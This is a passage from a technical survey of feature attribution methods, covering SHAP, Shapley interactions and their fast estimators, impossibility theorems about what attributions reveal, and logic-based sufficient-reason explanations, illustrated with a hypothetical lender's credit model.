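| Bird species in a photo (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For bikes, much of the gap comes from a single pair of features, the hour and whether it is a working day. For birds, even a model that combined 3 × 3 blocks of neighbouring image patches fell far short. Enouen and Liu conclude that SHAP oversimplifies the image network, though they say a better additive design might close some of the gap.

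Low-order terms seem to be enough to predict well from tabular data, but a particular trained model may also use high-order ones. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average size of the interactions in four kinds of classifier on four datasets, including German credit data. GAMs without interactions were fairly competitive, and allowing some interaction slightly improved accuracy on the harder datasets. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases, had very high-order interactions but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. A random forest predicting income also relied on high-order interactions.

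A GAM that matches the complex model's accuracy is weak evidence that the complex model is additive. A better test is to train the GAM to reproduce the model's outputs, as Enouen and Liu also suggest, and to compare scores rather than decisions. The best additive fit to the lender's model is LIME's equal-weights surrogate, 0.4A + 0.3B. It makes the same decision as the lender's model for all four kinds of applicant, so only comparing scores would reveal the interaction.

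Higher-order interactions are also harder to estimate. The joint part for two features combines four averages over the background data, and the joint part for seven features combines 128. Each average has its own sampling error. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which extend the foreign-card rule to more features. With enough background samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have needed too many samples to be practical. With too few samples, the estimates also showed lower-order effects that did not exist.

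### Finding the few interactions that matter

Exact values can still be computed for up to about 25 features. In *TT-FSI*, Kim and Lee (2026) calculated exact Faith-Shap values up to order 3 in about 8 seconds for models of the German credit data, which has 20 features. An existing exact program ran out of memory at 16 features. The 8 seconds seem to cover only calculating the interactions from the coalition values, not running the model on all the coalitions, since Kim and Lee report that the time doesn't depend on the model.

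For longer inputs, recent methods avoid checking every interaction by relying on most of them being negligible. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that a small fraction of interactions in language models were large and the vast majority were close to zero. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses techniques from error-correcting codes to choose which words to mask, and can then identify the large interactions without listing all the candidates. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX attributes positive sentiment to the pair "never" and "fails", whereas single-word methods attribute it to each word separately. SPEX handles about 1,000 input features, and it reproduced model outputs up to 20% better than single-feature methods did.

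SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of words matters jointly, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's outputs on masked texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. Its explanations were 15% to 25% more faithful than single-feature ones and needed only about 200 terms.

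"Faithful" here means reproducing the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, which is local fidelity over a very wide neighbourhood. A typical test text is missing about half its words. The gains show that interactions help to predict the model's behaviour on such fragments, but the model may behave differently on the original sentence. Butler and colleagues remark that SHAP did worse on this measure than a constant guess would. This comparison needs the same caution, because KernelSHAP gives most weight to nearly complete or nearly empty texts.

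*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees to the masked outputs but extracts the interactions with a much faster exact algorithm. ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ across 54 datasets, and it worked with more than 1,000 features. Many of the explained tabular models were boosted trees, which could favour a tree-based method, but its error was also lower for other kinds of model.

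The extracted interactions describe the imitator and may differ from the classifier's, so ProxySHAP can add a correction estimated from the imitator's errors. For interactions up to order k among n features, the variance of this correction can grow as n^(k−1) divided by the number of coalitions sampled. Thies and colleagues advise using it mainly with fewer than 30 features, or with far more than n^(k−1) coalitions. For triples among 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 coalitions. Without the correction, some error may remain however many coalitions are sampled.

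A lender with a boosted tree model is better off, because the same algorithm can compute that model's interactions exactly. Deciding what to show people is harder. With 20 features and interactions up to order 3, an explanation can have as many as 1,350 numbers. Even 200 would be far too many for a fraud screen or a refusal letter. Bordt and von Luxburg's charts are a compromise. Each feature gets one bar, divided into its separate effect and its share of the interactions in pairs, triples and larger groups. The applicant's bar for a missed payment would have segments of 0.20 and 0.05. She could see that part of the attribution is shared, but not with which feature.

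Naming the one pair with a large interaction would be more useful to her. Compared with the problem-free applicant, the complete explanation has only three numbers: 0.2 for the missed payment, 0.1 for high debt and 0.4 for having both. She can see from these that clearing her debt would remove both the 0.1 and the 0.4. The list can be both short and complete because the lender's model has only one interaction. When a model has hundreds of small interactions, leaving them out makes the list readable but can change the remaining numbers, as in the example with three problems.

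A model with many interaction terms can still be easy to describe. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier can be explained by showing the past cases whose labels it used, even though its decomposition has many high-order terms. The foreign-card rule also fits in one sentence, although an additive explanation of it needs a pair term whose sign changes from case to case.

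## What an attribution tells you about how the model behaves

Two hypothetical lenders use models with a single feature x, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1 among past customers. One model is f(x) = x and the other is f(x) = 2 − 6x². A customer with x = 0.5 applies to both. Because each model has only one feature, her Shapley value is her score minus the average score.

| Model | Score at x = 0.4 | Score at x = 0.5 | Score at x = 0.6 | Average score | SHAP value at x = 0.5 |
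|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 − 6x² | 1.04 | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.50 |

If high scores lead to refusal, she should lower x at the lender whose model is a straight line and raise it at the lender whose model is a curve. Her score and her SHAP value are the same at both, so she can't tell from them whether to raise or lower x. The calculation is exact, and a model with one feature has no correlations or interactions that could cause the problem. A SHAP value compares her score with an average over the whole range of x, and curves that behave differently near x = 0.5 can have the same average.

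The sign of a SHAP value can mislead even for the straight line. A customer at x = −0.5 gets a SHAP value of −0.5, although raising x would raise her score. If she knew that the model was linear and that the average x was 0, she could divide the SHAP value by x and recover the slope of 1. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) notes that a Shapley value does not show whether someone should increase or decrease a feature. It therefore reports a separate sign for each feature, which shows whether the person's value is below or above those of comparison cases that got the other decision.

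Models with the same scores near the customer can also produce very different attributions for her. Suppose f(x) = x when x is positive and f(x) = βx otherwise. The average score is (1 − β)/4, so the SHAP value at x = 0.5 is (1 + β)/4. That is 0.5 if β is 1, zero if β is −1, and −1 if β is −5, even though f(x) = x for every positive x in all three models.

A zero attribution is the most worrying of these, because people often take it to mean that the feature has no effect. Liu and colleagues (2021), for example, used Shapley values to judge which eligibility criteria a cancer trial could drop, and concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the trial's survival results.

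### The theorem and its premises

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove from four premises, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, that the same problem arises for a large class of methods and models.

The method must be complete, with the average score over the background data as the reference. It must also be linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP is complete and linear, as is integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but say it would need a different proof.

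The theorem does not cover LIME, plain gradients or SmoothGrad. It also does not cover *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which attributes a language model's output to its internal parts, because that method uses its scores only to compare parts. Adding the same constant to every one of its scores therefore changes nothing, so their sum has no fixed meaning. The fact that the theorem does not cover a method does not show that the method answers these questions any better.

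The theorem assumes that, for any behaviour the user wants to detect near the case, the class of possible models includes some that behave that way there and continue in straight lines elsewhere. Linear models don't meet this condition, but neural networks of moderate size do if they use the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Tree models produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but much the same argument works if you adjust the height of a step.

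Finally, some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. If the background is the training data, one row with a sufficiently different value of the feature meets this condition.

Suppose someone has to decide from the attributions alone whether the score is rising or falling as a feature increases, using any rule, including a random one. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "rising" for any rising model, and its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "falling" for any falling model. By the theorem, sensitivity plus specificity cannot exceed 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0, so no rule based on the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing. The same limit applies to deciding whether the score responds to small changes in the feature at all.

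The proof builds a rising model and a falling model with identical attributions:

1. Choose a behaviour for the score near the case, such as rising with slope 1. Let the model ignore all the other features, which then get attributions of zero.
2. Outside the neighbourhood, let the score continue in a straight line with an adjustable slope.
3. By linearity and completeness, the feature's attribution is the score minus the average score. Adjusting the slope changes the average, because some background data lie out there, but leaves the neighbourhood alone. Some slope therefore gives any attribution one likes.
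4. Do the same for a falling model, aiming for the same attribution.

The rule receives the same list for both models, so it outputs "rising" with the same probability, p, for each. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. Giving the user the score as well would not help, since the two models can also have the same score, as x and 2 − 6x² do at 0.5.

Han and colleagues showed that any surrogate must fit the model badly in some neighbourhood. Here, that neighbourhood is the one around the case being explained.

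The theorem assumes features that vary continuously. For a model with a single yes/no feature, the SHAP value correctly shows whether switching the feature would raise or lower the score. With two such features, it can have the wrong sign if the features interact. In the credit model, the refused applicant's Shapley value for her missed payment is three-eighths of its effect on people with high debt plus one-eighth of its effect on people with low debt, or 3/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.25. Suppose another lender's model gave 0.1 to applicants with neither problem, 0.8 to those with only a missed payment, 0.7 to those with only high debt and 0.6 to those with both. An applicant with both problems would get a Shapley value of +0.05 for her missed payment, even though removing it would raise her score from 0.6 to 0.7.

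Plain gradients do better for very small changes, because a gradient is the slope at the case itself. How small the change must be depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues state this result as though one neighbourhood size could work for a whole class of models, but their proof uses a size that depends on the model. If the size is fixed in advance, the claim is false for a rich class, because a model can be flat at exactly x = 0.5 and steep very close to it.

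### Average cases and trained networks

One objection to this theorem is that a rule does badly if it fails on a single pair of models, even if that pair is rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection with a result about randomly chosen models and with experiments on trained networks.

The random models have the form axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. We explain each model's output at x = 1. If m, the background average of xⁿ, is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign, opposite to the slope's, at least a quarter of the time. The attribution is a(1 − m) − 1 and the slope is na − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). That range always includes the interval from 1/2 to 2, and a falls in that interval with probability 28.6%.

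An error rate of a quarter is little better than you would get by ignoring the attribution and always answering "falling", because most of these models are falling at x = 1. That strategy is wrong 31% of the time for n = 2. For any n, using the attribution's sign improves on it by at most 2.3 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the background average of x is 0, a condition missing from the proposition. If the average of x were 0.7 and the average of x² were 0.51, the sign would be wrong only about 4% of the time for n = 2. The result also covers only one family of curves at one point, so it doesn't show how often attributions are misleading for real models.

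Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset from different random starting points, and explained 20 test cases per network. To measure how a network actually behaved, they moved one feature up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attribution predicted which direction gave the higher output, and whether its size predicted unusually large changes in the output. They repeated each check with 40 different cut-offs for the attribution.

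SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tables, but no better in many other cases. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were often simple enough for a gradient to describe them over the whole 10% range.

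These experiments also did not use the default LIME software. Their version drew 100 samples from a normal distribution around the case, with a standard deviation about a third of each feature's own, and did not sort values into bins. The default neighbourhood is far wider, so a lender using the standard package may not get the same results.

The test of direction understates how informative SHAP is, because it treats a larger attribution as evidence that the output rises with the feature. Even for a linear model, a feature's SHAP value changes sign when the feature is below its average. SHAP would therefore score near chance on this test, although a user who knew the averages could recover every direction. The sign change probably also explains why integrated gradients generally did worse with the average case as its baseline than with every feature at its minimum, since no feature can fall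 below its minimum.

The other test checks whether the output varies locally. It uses only the size of the attribution, so it largely avoids this problem, and I would give it more weight as evidence about SHAP. Both tests are reasons not to read a positive attribution as "more of this raises the score", as people commonly do.

*φ-Table* (2025) reports a related result for rankings that average SHAP values over many cases. In 100 simulated datasets, the outcome followed a known formula in which some features steadily raised or lowered it, one had a symmetric effect, and two others interacted. Many of the features that SHAP ranked highly had no clear direction of effect when *φ-Table* fitted a linear model to the outputs. We should expect this from a feature that works like 2 − 6x², which can change the score a lot but has no overall direction.

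### When an explanation rules something out

Bilodeau and colleagues consider specific questions, such as whether the score is rising. In a version of their paper dated November 30, 2026, Günther and colleagues ask whether someone who receives an explanation learns anything at all about the model's other predictions.

Their definition of an informative explanation starts with the class of models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. Her score rules out the models that would give her a different score, and the explanation rules out any that would give her a different explanation. On a random sample of other cases, the models that remain can produce only certain combinations of outputs. The explanation is informative if, with some probability above zero, the models that match both her score and the explanation can produce fewer combinations than the models that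 match her score alone. It is uninformative if, for samples of any size, it almost surely rules out no combination.

For a linear model, the score and the gradient together determine the whole model, so the gradient is informative. For a decision tree, the gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient excludes trees that split at exactly the customer's value, but moving such a split slightly gives another tree with the same outputs on the sample, so the gradient doesn't rule out any predictions. Prior knowledge can also make an explanation uninformative. Someone who already knows every weight of a linear model learns nothing from its gradient.

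Günther and colleagues prove three results about marginal SHAP when the features vary continuously:

- On decision trees of unlimited depth, it is uninformative.
- On GAMs whose component functions are trees of unlimited depth, it is uninformative.
- On decision trees with a fixed maximum depth, it is informative.

The proof for deep trees uses the fact that a customer's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for inputs that share at least one feature value with her. If features vary continuously, a randomly drawn case almost never shares an exact value with her. We can therefore build a new tree that copies the real model except in a tiny box around each sampled case, where it gives whatever output we choose. The boxes are small enough to exclude every input that shares a value with the customer. These changes may shift the average score, but we can restore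 it by changing the output in one more region that also excludes those inputs. The new tree then gives the customer the same score and the same SHAP values as the real model, so her explanation can't rule out the outputs we chose for the sampled cases.

The result for GAMs is more surprising, because SHAP recovers each component function exactly, up to a constant, at the customer's own value. The proof changes only one component function. It keeps that function the same near the customer's value, adjusts it near the sampled cases to produce the chosen outputs, and sets it elsewhere to a constant that keeps its average unchanged. All of her attributions therefore stay the same. They faithfully explain her own score, but they don't constrain the component functions at other values.

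More explanations don't help, because the results for deep trees and deep GAMs hold for any finite number of cases with their SHAP values. An auditor who plots 10,000 attributions from a GAM sees each curve at the plotted values, but a deep enough tree could still output anything in the gaps between them. In practice she would assume that the curve doesn't jump wildly between neighbouring points, which is usually sensible, but the attributions don't justify that assumption.

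The proofs fail for features with only a few possible values, because a random case will often share a value with the customer. In the lender's table, every applicant with at least one of the three problems shares a value with the refused applicant. Many features in real credit files are counts or categories, so the theorem applies less well to these files than to laboratory measurements.

Correlated features can make SHAP less informative. Günther and colleagues also consider two features on a coarse grid, where the model gives one output per cell. SHAP is informative if the data cover the whole grid. If the two features are always equal and the recipient already knows the average score, SHAP is uninformative however coarse the grid is. The attributions then depend on cells that contain no real cases, so changing the model's outputs in those cells can produce any of the permitted attributions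 without changing any real prediction. The same thing happened when the lender's formula gained a term for applicants who cannot exist.

### What the guarantee for shallow trees is worth

The proof for trees of limited depth relies on the fact that a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. It uses a sample of cases whose outputs a tree can match only by using every leaf. Matching them determines the tree's output almost everywhere, and so closely determines its average score. But the recipient already knows the real average, because it is her score minus the sum of her SHAP values. The outputs used in the proof would require a different average, so a tree can produce them if it has to match only her score, but not if it also has to match her SHAP values.

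An informative explanation may still not tell the recipient what she wants to know. For example, a customer at x = 0.5 might get a score of 0.5 and a SHAP value of 0.5 from a tree with a single split. Subtracting the SHAP value from the score gives an average score of 0, so she learns that the other leaf must have a negative value. But she can't tell whether to raise or lower x to reduce her score. Her explanation fits a tree that gives −0.5 below x = 0 and 0.5 above it, where she would have to lower x. It fits equally well a tree that gives 0.5 below x = 0.6 and −2 above it, where she would have to raise x. Günther and colleagues themselves call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation.

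The guarantee also weakens rapidly as trees get deeper. With several features, the proof uses more than 2^K sampled cases for trees of depth K, or more than 64 for depth 6. It also uses 2^(d−1) cases for d features, which is 524,288 for 20 features. Some of these cases must fall into extremely small boxes close to the customer. The definition requires only that the probability of this be above zero, so it may be far too small to matter.

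The theorem is about single trees, but lenders mostly use sums of trees. We can write a sum of 500 trees of depth 6 as one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, and so on, which gives a maximum depth of 500 × 6 = 3,000. The proof would then need more than 2^3000 cases. The boosted model is much less flexible than a single tree of that depth can be, because it has at most 32,000 leaf values and so can't match arbitrary outputs on more than 32,000 cases. SHAP may therefore become informative for such models with far smaller samples, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

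### Objections to both theorems

A real credit model probably doesn't have the tiny boxes of odd behaviour around particular people that these proofs use, but Bilodeau and colleagues say their theorem still holds if the class is limited to models that are never steeper than some fixed amount. For example, neither |x| nor 1 − |x| is ever steeper than 1. In both models, the customer at x = 0.5 has a score of 0.5 and the average score is also 0.5, so the SHAP value is 0, but the score is rising in the first model and falling in the second.

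A limit on how fast the slope changes is more useful. Suppose the customer with a SHAP value of 0.5 knew that the slope never changes by more than 1 when x changes by 1. Her score differs from the average by half the slope at her own value, give or take 7/24, so that slope must be between 0.42 and 1.58, and she could be sure that the score is rising. Günther and colleagues prove something similar for gradients, which are uninformative for differentiable models in general but informative when both the slope and its rate of change are limited. This kind of guarantee isn't possible for boosted trees, because their outputs jump at every split.

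The theorems require certainty, but people seldom need an explanation to exclude every alternative. If most credit models that give a missed payment a large positive attribution would lower the score if the payment had not been missed, the attribution is decent evidence despite the exceptions. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to measure how common the exceptions are, but their experiments cover small networks rather than the tree ensembles that lenders prefer. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework counts only what a recipient can exclude with certainty, and they leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work. This seems to me the most serious gap in both theories, because a sensible analyst would use attributions to draw probable conclusions.

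The harm a misleading attribution does depends on how it is used. Günther and colleagues accept that attributions are useful in debugging and exploratory analysis, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. An engineer can check an attribution by changing the feature and running the model again, which a refused applicant usually can't do.

**Users know other things about the model.** Günther and colleagues reply that their definition already allows for such knowledge, because the class of possible models contains only those consistent with what the user knows. If she knows that a lender forces its scores to rise with every missed payment, the class contains only models that do so. But then she already knows the direction of the effect without an attribution. For an attribution to help, her background knowledge must make it informative without already answering the question.

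In the credit example, suppose the refused applicant knows that the model uses only missed payments and high debt, that each applies to half of past applicants independently of the other, and that scores are always between 0 and 1. She also knows that her score is 0.8 and that her SHAP values are 0.25 for the missed payment and 0.20 for the high debt. She can then work out that her score would be between 0 and 0.25 without the missed payment, and between 0.10 and 0.35 without the high debt. Both ranges are below the threshold of 0.5, so either change would have got her the loan. She couldn't conclude this from the two SHAP values alone, without knowing how the model is built. Günther and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation should come with information about the model's complexity.

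## Features that are logically necessary for a decision

The refused applicant could work out what would have changed her decision only because she knew a good deal about how the lender's model was built. A program with access to the whole model can answer the same question by logic, without averaging over applicants. It looks for a **sufficient reason**, also called an abductive explanation, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Removing any value from the set loses the guarantee.

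The applicant's refusal has only one sufficient reason, her missed payment together with her high debt. Anyone who has both gets a score of 0.8. Neither is enough alone, because the score could then be as low as 0.3 or 0.2. Credit history makes no difference.

A feature is relevant to a decision if at least one sufficient reason contains it, and irrelevant otherwise. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) also defines a necessary feature as one that every sufficient reason contains. For the refused applicant, A and B are both necessary and C is irrelevant. An applicant with none of the three problems has two sufficient reasons, a clean payment record and low debt, because either one alone keeps the score at 0.3 or below. For that applicant, A and B are relevant, but neither is necessary.

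A decision can also be explained by the smallest sets of changes that would reverse it. The refused applicant needs to lose only one of the two problems, while the problem-free applicant would have to acquire both. Every such set must include a feature from every sufficient reason, because a reason left unchanged would still guarantee the original decision. The same features therefore appear in the sufficient reasons and in the smallest sets of changes. A necessary feature is one that can reverse the decision when changed alone, and an irrelevant feature is in none of these sets.

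### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values and found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. They also found that irrelevant features often had non-zero exact values, which is a worse problem for the theory.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a decision tree with four yes/no features. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the case being explained, all four features are 0, so the output is 0. The only sufficient reason is that features 2, 3 and 4 are all 0. Changing any one of them changes the output to 1, but feature 1 is irrelevant because it can't affect the output while the other three stay at 0.

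For the Shapley values, all 16 inputs are equally likely, so the marginal and conditional value functions agree. Features 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable, so the expected output depends only on how many of them are known and on whether feature 1 is known:

| How many of features 2, 3 and 4 are known | Expected output, feature 1 unknown | Expected output, feature 1 known | Rise when feature 1 joins |
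|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 is equally likely to join at each of the four stages, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 0.172. The four values must sum to −0.1875, the output minus the average output. That leaves −0.359 for the other three features, or −0.120 each, so feature 1 has the largest value even though it is irrelevant.

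This doesn't break the dummy axiom, which gives zero only to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Feature 1 adds something to every coalition except the last. Learning that it is 0 rules out half of the inputs, all of which the tree maps to 0, so the expected output doubles. Feature 1 doesn't matter at this input, but it does at others. If feature 2 were 1, for example, switching feature 1 would change the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value averages over those other inputs too.

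Relevant features can also get a Shapley value of zero. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses a tree that outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the tree outputs −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when feature 2 is 1. When both features are 1, feature 1 alone fixes the output. But adding feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after feature 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes average to zero, so feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero, while feature 2 has a value of 0.25.

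When the output is a number, relevance depends on how large a change counts. Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.5 and don't count a change of exactly 0.5. By that definition feature 2 is also a sufficient reason, and therefore relevant, because the output is always 1 or 1.5 when feature 2 is 1. With any smaller tolerance, feature 2 would not be sufficient and the example would work as intended. If a lender used this tree and refused everyone scoring 0.5 or more, both features would be relevant, as they are with a tolerance of 0.5.

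In December 2024 the same researchers extended the counterexamples to Lipschitz-continuous models, whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes one such model with two features that range from 0 to 2. Its output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When both features are 1, the expected outputs match those of the tree, so the attributions are again 0 and 0.25.

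Smoothness doesn't prevent SHAP from failing in this example, but the example is sensitive to small changes in the first feature. If that feature were 0.95, the output could fall from 0.95 to 0.60 as the second feature rose, and both features would be relevant at the tolerances the paper considers. A small measurement error can therefore change which features are relevant.

### How often the two disagree

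Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 functions of four yes/no features that are not constant. "Larger" here ignores the sign.

| Failure for at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature has zero while an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |
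| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.90% |

These shares overstate how often a single explanation would mislead someone, because a function is counted if the explanation fails on any one of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature ranked first for 1,664 of about 1.05 million inputs, or one in 630. The count also weights all functions equally. Each feature pushes the output in only one direction in fewer than one in twenty of these functions, but this pattern is probably more common in credit models.

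*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that these failures also occur in larger models, with any number of features above two or three. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found them in classifiers with more than two classes and with features that take more than two values.

The most common failure occurs in the lender's own model. For example, an applicant with a missed payment and low debt scores 0.3 and gets the loan. Low debt alone guarantees this decision, so the missed payment is irrelevant, but its marginal Shapley value is 0.15.

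That figure is correct. The missed payment raised the applicant's score from 0.1 to 0.3, but it couldn't raise it to 0.5 while the debt was low. The Shapley value and relevance can differ because a Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between the score and an average over background data, while relevance concerns only whether the decision could have gone the other way. They still differ when the decision itself, coded as 0 or 1, is explained instead of the score, because the missed payment gets 0.125 for its effect on background applicants with high debt.

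Marques-Silva and Huang have a fair complaint about how people describe Shapley values. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's assurance that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Readers will naturally take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained, and the four-feature tree is a counterexample to that reading. But Marques-Silva and Huang also call the whole concept "fundamentally flawed", which is a stronger claim than their examples support.

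Relevance is the better guide for a refused applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision, because every relevant feature belongs to some smallest change that would reverse it. It doesn't show her how close the decision was, since someone refused with a score of 0.51 could have the same sufficient reason. An auditor who wants to know whether the model ever uses a feature needs a different test, because a feature that is irrelevant to one applicant's decision may determine the next.

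### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the value function, which they identify as the fault. In their 2024 proposal, v(S) is 1 if the features in S are enough to guarantee the decision, and 0 if they are not. A feature's corrected score is the share of all feature orderings in which adding it makes the set sufficient. The scores are never negative, they sum to 1, and a score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same construction in 1954 to measure the power of voters.

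The refused applicant's corrected scores are 1/2 for the missed payment, 1/2 for high debt and 0 for the short history. In the four-feature tree, feature 1 gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. The corrected scores also work when the classes are names without numeric values. Ordinary Shapley values average numbers, so they would change if someone renumbered the classes. In practice, people avoid this by explaining the model's score for one class.

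The corrected scores lose a lot of information. The refused applicant and the problem-free applicant both get 1/2, 1/2 and 0, although reversing the decision would take one change for the first and two for the second. Létoffé and colleagues prove the general theorem behind this match, which is that scoring features by their part in sufficient reasons gives the same numbers as scoring them by their part in possible changes. They present this as a strength, but for the applicant it means the reasons themselves are more useful than the scores.

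A milder correction, sSHAP, runs the ordinary SHAP software on a 0/1 output that records whether the decision stays the same. Across six small decision trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, while sSHAP never did. But sSHAP can't correct the scores for the four-feature tree, because that tree's output is already 0 or 1 and sSHAP only reverses their signs. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops more scores of this kind and relates them to adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ from the case in few features but get a different output.

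For complex models, checking sufficiency over all inputs is too slow, so the program nuSHAP, which Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) introduced in *The Explanation Game*, checks it only on a sample and estimates the scores from random orders. The sample can be the training data, which would be a bad choice for the lender. Every past applicant with high debt and a short history was refused, because all of them had also missed a payment. High debt and short history would therefore pass as a second sufficient reason. The corrected scores would become 1/6 for the missed payment, 2/3 for high debt and 1/6 for the short history, so the unused column would get credit again, as it did with the conditional value function.

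Sparse data are a problem here too. If no other customer in the data has exactly the same income, income alone counts as a sufficient reason for the decision, unless near matches are treated as matches, which Marques-Silva and colleagues allow.

Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 overview scores the agreement between nuSHAP and SHAP feature rankings from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top three features. For boosted trees, average agreement on three datasets ranged from 0.05 to 0.43, depending on the dataset and on whether the SHAP ranking took account of the values' signs. Marques-Silva and colleagues regard their own experiments of this kind as conclusive evidence against SHAP. Low agreement confirms that the two scores measure different things, but it can't show which one a user should want.

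On the same boosted trees, nuSHAP took 1.7 to 4.5 seconds on average and SHAP took 6.8 to 28.2. This comparison favours nuSHAP because nuSHAP reused the samples that SHAP had drawn, and because the researchers ran a general sampling version of SHAP instead of the much faster TreeSHAP.

### How far exact computation reaches

As of April 2026, there was no fast exact algorithm for the corrected scores, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains why a general one is unlikely. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers. Computing a score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant must be at least as hard, because the score would show whether the feature is relevant. For some logic circuits, corrected scores are NP-hard to compute even though ordinary Shapley values are easy.

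A program can efficiently list all the smallest changes that reverse a single decision tree's decision. For boosted trees, checking whether a decision is guaranteed can be as hard as the satisfiability problem in the worst case, because one small tree can test each clause of a logical formula, and the sum of the trees reaches its maximum only if some input satisfies every clause. But Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for one common class of such optimisation problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware.

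For a linear model, a simple program can find a smallest possible sufficient reason. It calculates how far the score is above the threshold, then frees features one by one, starting with those that could lower the score least, until freeing another could change the decision. The features still fixed are the sufficient reason. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) studies linear models that can also return no decision, as when a lender refers a borderline application to a person. Explaining a referral is NP-hard, because the score must stay between two limits and freeing a feature can reduce the distance to both. The paper's program was still faster than the methods it was compared with, for both decisions and referrals.

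These explanations take far longer to compute for neural networks. Most methods guarantee the decision only when the other inputs change by limited amounts, and they still need a proof for each feature they try to let vary. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tested one such method, VeriX, on a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, and found that its running time rose steeply as the images grew from 100 to 2,500 pixels.

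In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), standard explanations took about 45 minutes per image for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and more than 7 hours per image for a larger one that classifies colour photographs. A much faster variant gave explanations less than 3% longer. It drops a pixel only when the verification program can prove that this is safe, so it sometimes keeps pixels it could have dropped. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar compromise. It uses approximate bounds on the network's output to discard many irrelevant inputs at once, and its explanations were shorter and quicker to compute than those of VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX.

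Additive models also avoid the worst cases, because a program can find each feature's most damaging value separately. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends provable explanations to additive neural networks with interactions of any order.

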